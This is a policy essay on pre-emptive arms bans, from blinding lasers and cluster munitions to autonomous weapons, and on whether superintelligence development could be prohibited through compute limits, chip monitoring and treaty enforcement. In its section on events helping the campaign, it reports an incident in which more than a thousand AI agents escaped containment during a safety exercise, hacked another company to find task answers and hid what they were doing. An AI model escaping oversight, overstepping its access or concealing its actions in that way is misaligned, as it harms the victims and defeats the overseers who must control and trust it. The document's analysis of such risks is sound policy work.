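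Campaigners against blinding lasers relied on an injury that everyone could imagine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, where specialists examined how a laser would affect a soldier's eyes and the rest of his life. Surgeons could not repair the damage, no prosthesis could replace the lost sight, and depression and isolation were likely to follow. These findings also countered the argument that blinding an enemy was kinder than killing him. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet that linked lasers to the gas of the First World War, which had blinded soldiers within living memory. Early the next year, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons for sale, and governments could no longer dismiss the danger as remote.

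Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban. They wanted lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol allowed those uses and did not cover accidental blinding. Few saw much military value in blinding people deliberately. The United States cancelled its research programme and switched from opposing the ban to leading the effort for it.

An earlier pre-emptive ban failed when the weapon proved useful. In 1899 governments at The Hague prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons could hardly hit anything. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, supported renewal because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. A promising weapon can therefore create support for a ban among states that expect to lose from it, but here the states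 that expected to gain prevailed, and in 1911 an Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane.

Autonomous weapons are more like the aeroplane than the blinding laser, because the leading armies already want them. Early rules can still be useful. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets, though narrowly worded, helped later governments argue against expanding bullets in 1899.

### Cluster munitions: a ban without the major powers

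A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and kill farmers and children for years afterward. Garcia's *Banning Evil* (2012) applied Nadelmann's stages to the campaign against these weapons, helping to extend his scheme from crime to arms control.

In Garcia's account, campaigners against cluster munitions shifted the debate from disarmament to humanitarian harm. The 2006 war in Lebanon gave them evidence, because the bomblets failed to explode far more often than armies had expected. CCW talks collapsed that November, and Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, even though Garcia reports that cluster munitions made up 40 per cent of its own arsenal. Forty-six states committed themselves to a treaty in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, which was stage four in Nadelmann's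 model. The convention bans making, keeping, transferring and using the weapons. It requires parties to impose criminal penalties on people under their control, which brings it closer to Nadelmann's kind of regime than most arms treaties are.

Britain signed, although its army had often used cluster munitions. China, Russia, the United States, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil did not join. Garcia nevertheless expected the stigma to affect them too, and thought it "highly unlikely" that any country aspiring to the moral high ground would use the weapons again.

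That forecast has not held up well. Russia used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine from February 2022, and Ukraine used them too. In the first days of the invasion, the White House said Russian use might be a war crime. In July 2023, the United States began sending its own cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. The United States had also abandoned a promise that Garcia counted as progress, which was to stop using, after 2018, cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded.

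The cluster munitions convention also lost a member in March 2025, when Lithuania left, citing the threat from Russia. That year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the separate treaty against landmines. Garcia had already noted that Finland withdrew its support for the cluster munitions ban over fear of Russia, but treated this as an obstacle to the regime's growth rather than a threat to the regime itself.

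Still, more than 100 states remain in the convention, and as of 2025 none was known to have used the weapons after joining. The ban has restrained its members much more than outsiders, and it has been weakest among states that expect to fight a larger neighbour. Several of those states abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

### Why autonomy is harder to ban

Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied these earlier successes too closely. Landmines and laser rifles are objects, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that soldiers may switch on for one task and off for the next. Autonomy also causes no characteristic wound, so campaigners can't point to an injury like a missing leg or a blinded eye. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but also makes the problem sound like science fiction, and that same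 impression delayed the ban on lasers.

They also doubt the campaign's early legal argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology could make it obsolete. They would rather argue from human dignity that a machine should not decide who dies, even if it decides accurately. They propose replacing the demand for a ban with a positive duty to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, because a treaty can state such a duty without listing every machine it covers.

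This advice seems sound, but "human control" would then need a definition. Bode and Huelss point out that it could mean anything from careful deliberation over each target to a few seconds to veto the computer's choice. If those few seconds were enough to satisfy a duty of human control, the duty would change very little.

Nadelmann's checklist of traits that defeat enforcement gives a discouraging result too:

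- **Resources and expertise.** A small armed drone needs a camera, a processor and motors, all of which have civilian uses. Writing reliable targeting software takes skill, but copying it takes almost none.
- **Concealment.** Rosert and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remote-controlled one. Bode and Huelss describe many existing weapons as arguably "only a software update away" from greater autonomy. An army could remove the software before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.
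- **Reporting.** Survivors can describe an attack, but they cannot tell whether a person or a program chose them. The best evidence would be in the weapon's own records, which the attacker normally holds.
- **Demand.** Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and waiting for a human decision slows an attack. Autonomy solves both problems.

Autonomous weapons are at least as easy to hide as biological weapons, and demand for them is much greater. Neither the biological nor the chemical weapons ban faced this combination to the same degree.

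Some rules would be easier to enforce than a general ban. A treaty could require armies to record who authorised each attack and to produce the record when investigators ask. Governments could falsify the records or refuse to hand them over, but under such a rule courts would at least have an identified commander they could try.

### Practice before law

While diplomats discuss which autonomous weapons should be acceptable, armies are making some of them normal through everyday practice. Bode and Huelss argue that studies of norms pay too much attention to public debate and too little to how soldiers and engineers routinely develop, test and use weapons. These routines create "procedural norms", standards of what works well in an organisation, and people can come to see an efficient practice as the right one.

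Bode and Huelss use the example of American strikes on suspected terrorists with remote-controlled drones. Lawyers disputed the strikes' legality, but they became routine, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. Bode and Huelss expect autonomous weapons to follow a similar path, with people keeping formal authority over decisions that happen too fast for them to understand.

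Events since 2018 largely support them. Deen quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that drones accounted for most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Most drones there still have human pilots, but the war has given armies a strong reason to automate them. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference. By the time the experts report in 2028, governments may be negotiating over weapons their forces already depend on.

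Yet a weapon can still be banned after it is in wide use. Both sides in the First World War used gas routinely, and governments banned its use seven years after the war ended. Visible horror can discredit an established practice, and a massacre by autonomous drones might do so here. But people would have to know that the drones had acted autonomously, which is the hardest fact to prove.

### With the major powers or without them

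Supporters of a treaty can keep working for consensus in the CCW, or they can negotiate among themselves, as Norway and its partners did.

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that it includes the states that build the weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would mostly bind armies that were unlikely to use advanced autonomous weapons anyway. Even a modest rule on human control could matter more if those four accepted it. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving because the campaign had too few supporters and no leading state comparable to Norway. They suggested that the CCW's parties vote rather than seek consensus, which is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require.

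That suggestion looked less practical in November 2026, when Russia blocked the conference from adopting even its rules of procedure. According to a Brazilian diplomat cited by Stanciuc, the states that wanted binding rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. A vote would not solve the underlying problem either, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and Russia could decline to join if outvoted.

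The case for leaving the CCW is that a treaty could be negotiated faster and written more clearly elsewhere. The landmine treaty took 14 months to negotiate outside the CCW and the cluster munitions treaty about 15, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A willing group of states could write a clear prohibition without letting opponents veto the wording. It would also start from a stronger position than Norway did on cluster munitions, with nearly 100 potential supporters compared with the 46 states that committed themselves in Oslo. The seven states behind the 2026 proposal could provide the leadership that Rosert and Sauer found missing.

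A treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably establish a norm long before it changed how the strongest armies fight. Its supporters would rely on stigma to influence states that hadn't joined, but a government under attack can quickly set stigma aside, as the use of cluster munitions has shown. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also relies on stigma to influence outsiders. Although 122 states voted to adopt it, no nuclear-armed state has joined.

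Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the CCW produces anything meaningful by 2028. He reports that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere. Waiting until then would give the major powers a last chance to agree and let supporters show that they had tried, but it would also give armies two more years to make autonomous attacks routine. If Russia and the United States continue to reject binding rules, the delay will achieve little, and supporters would do better to prepare their own text now, while the Geneva talks continue.

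## Could the development of superintelligence be prohibited worldwide?

Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so a ban would be pre-emptive, like the ban on blinding lasers. But armies had little use for blinding lasers, whereas several leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence. Nadelmann's stages and enforceability checklist fit such a ban imperfectly, because he studied offences that society could survive.

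### Who wants a ban, and for how long

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Statement leaves open who would judge whether the conditions were met and how anyone would enforce the ban.

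The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted a treaty for such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They believe that developers are not on track to learn how to keep such a system aligned with human interests, and that a misaligned one would plausibly cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

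Legislators in two countries have introduced bills. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

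Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed the British bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government called the bill the wrong approach, and such backbench bills seldom become law without government support.

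The Statement and the MIRI draft describe a moratorium that would end once certain conditions were met, while Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None specified when the whole agreement should end, and they mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state could leave.

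Finke separates a "relaxation condition", which loosens the limits on AI, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. A condition such as expert consensus on safety closely tracks the actual danger, but governments may not accept the experts' verdict. A fixed date is unambiguous, but it may arrive before the danger has passed, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race ahead. Finke recommends a fixed first term, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

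Governments would probably sign a moratorium of this kind more readily than a permanent ban, because those that hope to benefit from superintelligence would only have to postpone it. But there would be recurring disputes over whether to end the moratorium. The Statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" would be especially easy to dispute, since there is no agreed way to measure it.

### How far governments have gone

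Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Technology executives were urging the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, instead told the Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House the same week. Afterwards the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China,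 in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control".

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham adopted the forum that the 70 lawmakers had suggested, but not the ban. Britain's domestic AI rules are also unsettled. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in them.

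None of these three governments has proposed outlawing superintelligence. The campaign against superintelligence therefore seems to be late in Nadelmann's second stage, in which an activity is redefined as an evil. The treaty draft and the bills are early moves towards the third stage, in which advocates push for a ban. The movement against autonomous weapons, which many governments already support, is well ahead.

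Events have helped this redefinition. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. The agents were looking for the answers to a task they had been set, and they tried to hide what they were doing. Incidents like this give campaigners a real event to point to before the feared technology exists, which opponents of blinding lasers did not have.

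### What the MIRI draft would limit

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations that adjust its internal settings. Scher and colleagues would limit the number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the number of chips that anyone may keep unmonitored. They measure chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

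| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

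These compute thresholds are strict. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers would need a special exemption to train new ones at that scale.

The chip limit and the compute thresholds work together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in training under good conditions, so 16 of them, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Someone who hid that many chips could reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² FLOP, in about a week. Reaching the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about two years.

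Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that would take the 16 hidden chips two years today could take them eight months after one year of progress, 80 days after two, and nine days after four. Governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring ordinary computers.

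The current pace may be faster. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. That figure measures task performance and does not convert directly into savings in FLOP. But if those savings had also doubled in pace, to a factor of nine each year, hidden chips would reach the nine-day mark after two years instead of four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have delivered about two years' worth of savings by itself.

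MIRI's answer is to restrict research too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI proposal from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict work on better training methods, more efficient chips and alternatives to machine learning. Each country would have to punish researchers who broke the rules, and one annotation raises the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Because its criminal law would reach individuals everywhere, the treaty would be a global prohibition regime in Nadelmann's sense.

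Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's estimate suggests that AI is near this point or has partly reached it. A treaty negotiated in 2027 could therefore need more intrusive inspections than MIRI's 2025 draft requires.

### Could governments enforce it?

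The concentration of chip manufacturing is the best reason to think a ban could work. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Drugs and pathogens have no comparable bottleneck, but China is developing its own chip supply chain, which could weaken this one.

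Larger computing sites are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 chips or more from their buildings and power consumption. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A ban on today's largest training runs would thus be about as verifiable as a ban on chemical arsenals, but as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, it would become harder to verify, more like the ban on biological weapons.

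Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people currently have the expertise to contribute to the restricted research. But knowledge spreads through publications, job changes and open-weight models, which anyone can download. No government can recall the downloaded copies. The draft would limit further training of these models. An inspector could detect such training in a large data centre but would be unlikely to detect it in a private office.

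Training a forbidden model harms nobody, so no victim would report it. But large projects need many employees, and some already object to the work. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the Sanders–Casar bill. The MIRI proposal would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Exposure is therefore more likely than in the drug trade, where buyer and seller both want secrecy, though the difference is smaller in a state that can punish its scientists' families.

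Demand for superintelligence is the greatest obstacle to a ban, because companies expect enormous profits and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead within a year if it stopped alone. China has no reason to stop alone either. A joint halt would let both countries stop without falling behind, but only if each could verify that the other had stopped.

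The MIRI versions also differ on who would make decisions. Scher and colleagues put only the United States and China on the governing council at first and require them to agree, which appears to let either block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. The alternative version has a 15-member council that could approve inspections by majority vote. Without a veto, both powers would probably be unwilling to join.

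### The case against a ban

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, dismissed the Statement as too vague to turn into policy. The Sanders–Casar bill supports that criticism. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than outperforming people at essentially everything. Reason points out that the bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. The criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations. Trump has added to the confusion by calling all AI "super intelligence".

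Numerical limits largely solve the problem of vagueness. Under the MIRI draft, a prosecutor would need to show that a company had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP without permission, not that the result was superintelligent. However, the law would also cover harmless projects and could miss a dangerous one that used little computation. Ball's objection is therefore strong against the Statement and the American bill, but much weaker against a treaty with compute thresholds.

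Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has long argued that such controls are premature. In 2024 he said that researchers should first have the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That position is hard to maintain now that AI is speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows which training run will cross a dangerous threshold, so a limit must come early to be useful. Early limits can still miss dangerous systems, because a design unlike today's models might need far fewer chips.

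Another objection is that prohibition would drive the work underground, where nobody could check its safety. This objection is weak for private companies, which could not easily hide a huge data centre and would lose most of their investors and customers. It is more serious for governments. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secret state projects could undermine their proposed agreement.

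The objection that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits is harder to answer. The MIRI draft would keep existing models available and allow its governing body to exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other specialised systems. But a decades-long halt could delay cures and economic growth. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting increase in growth rates. If they were right, the annual cost of a ban could eventually far exceed what Britain gave up to suppress the slave trade.

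A ban could also threaten civil liberties. MIRI's proposed verification measures include monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of former AI researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate far more power in the hands of whoever controlled it. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it does little to reassure researchers in a country whose government already misuses surveillance.

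### When one violation is too many

Nadelmann's fifth stage allows for occasional violations, such as the capture of a ship by pirates, because each one does limited damage. Supporters of a superintelligence ban set a much higher standard. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. If they are right about the danger, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would be a catastrophe.

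This standard is more achievable than it sounds, because a violation takes time to complete. Inspectors could fail to deter some attempts as long as they discovered each serious one before it succeeded, which is feasible while training requires thousands of chips. A ban that eventually failed could also be valuable. If it lasted twenty years, researchers would have had that time to work out how to control superintelligence, whereas the time gained by a nuclear treaty doesn't lead to a comparable solution to nuclear weapons.

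The sacrifices worth making for a ban depend on how likely disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to accept a halt lasting decades, whereas a 10 per cent chance easily justifies even very burdensome precautions.

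Supporters' belief that one failure could be fatal also shapes how they would treat states that refuse to join. *If Anyone Builds It* includes "Protective Actions", which would allow parties to the treaty, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that have not joined. Britain used force against slave traders under foreign flags, but it was usually much stronger than the countries it coerced. An attack on data centres in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that killed millions, so the threat would be least credible against the states most able to build superintelligence.
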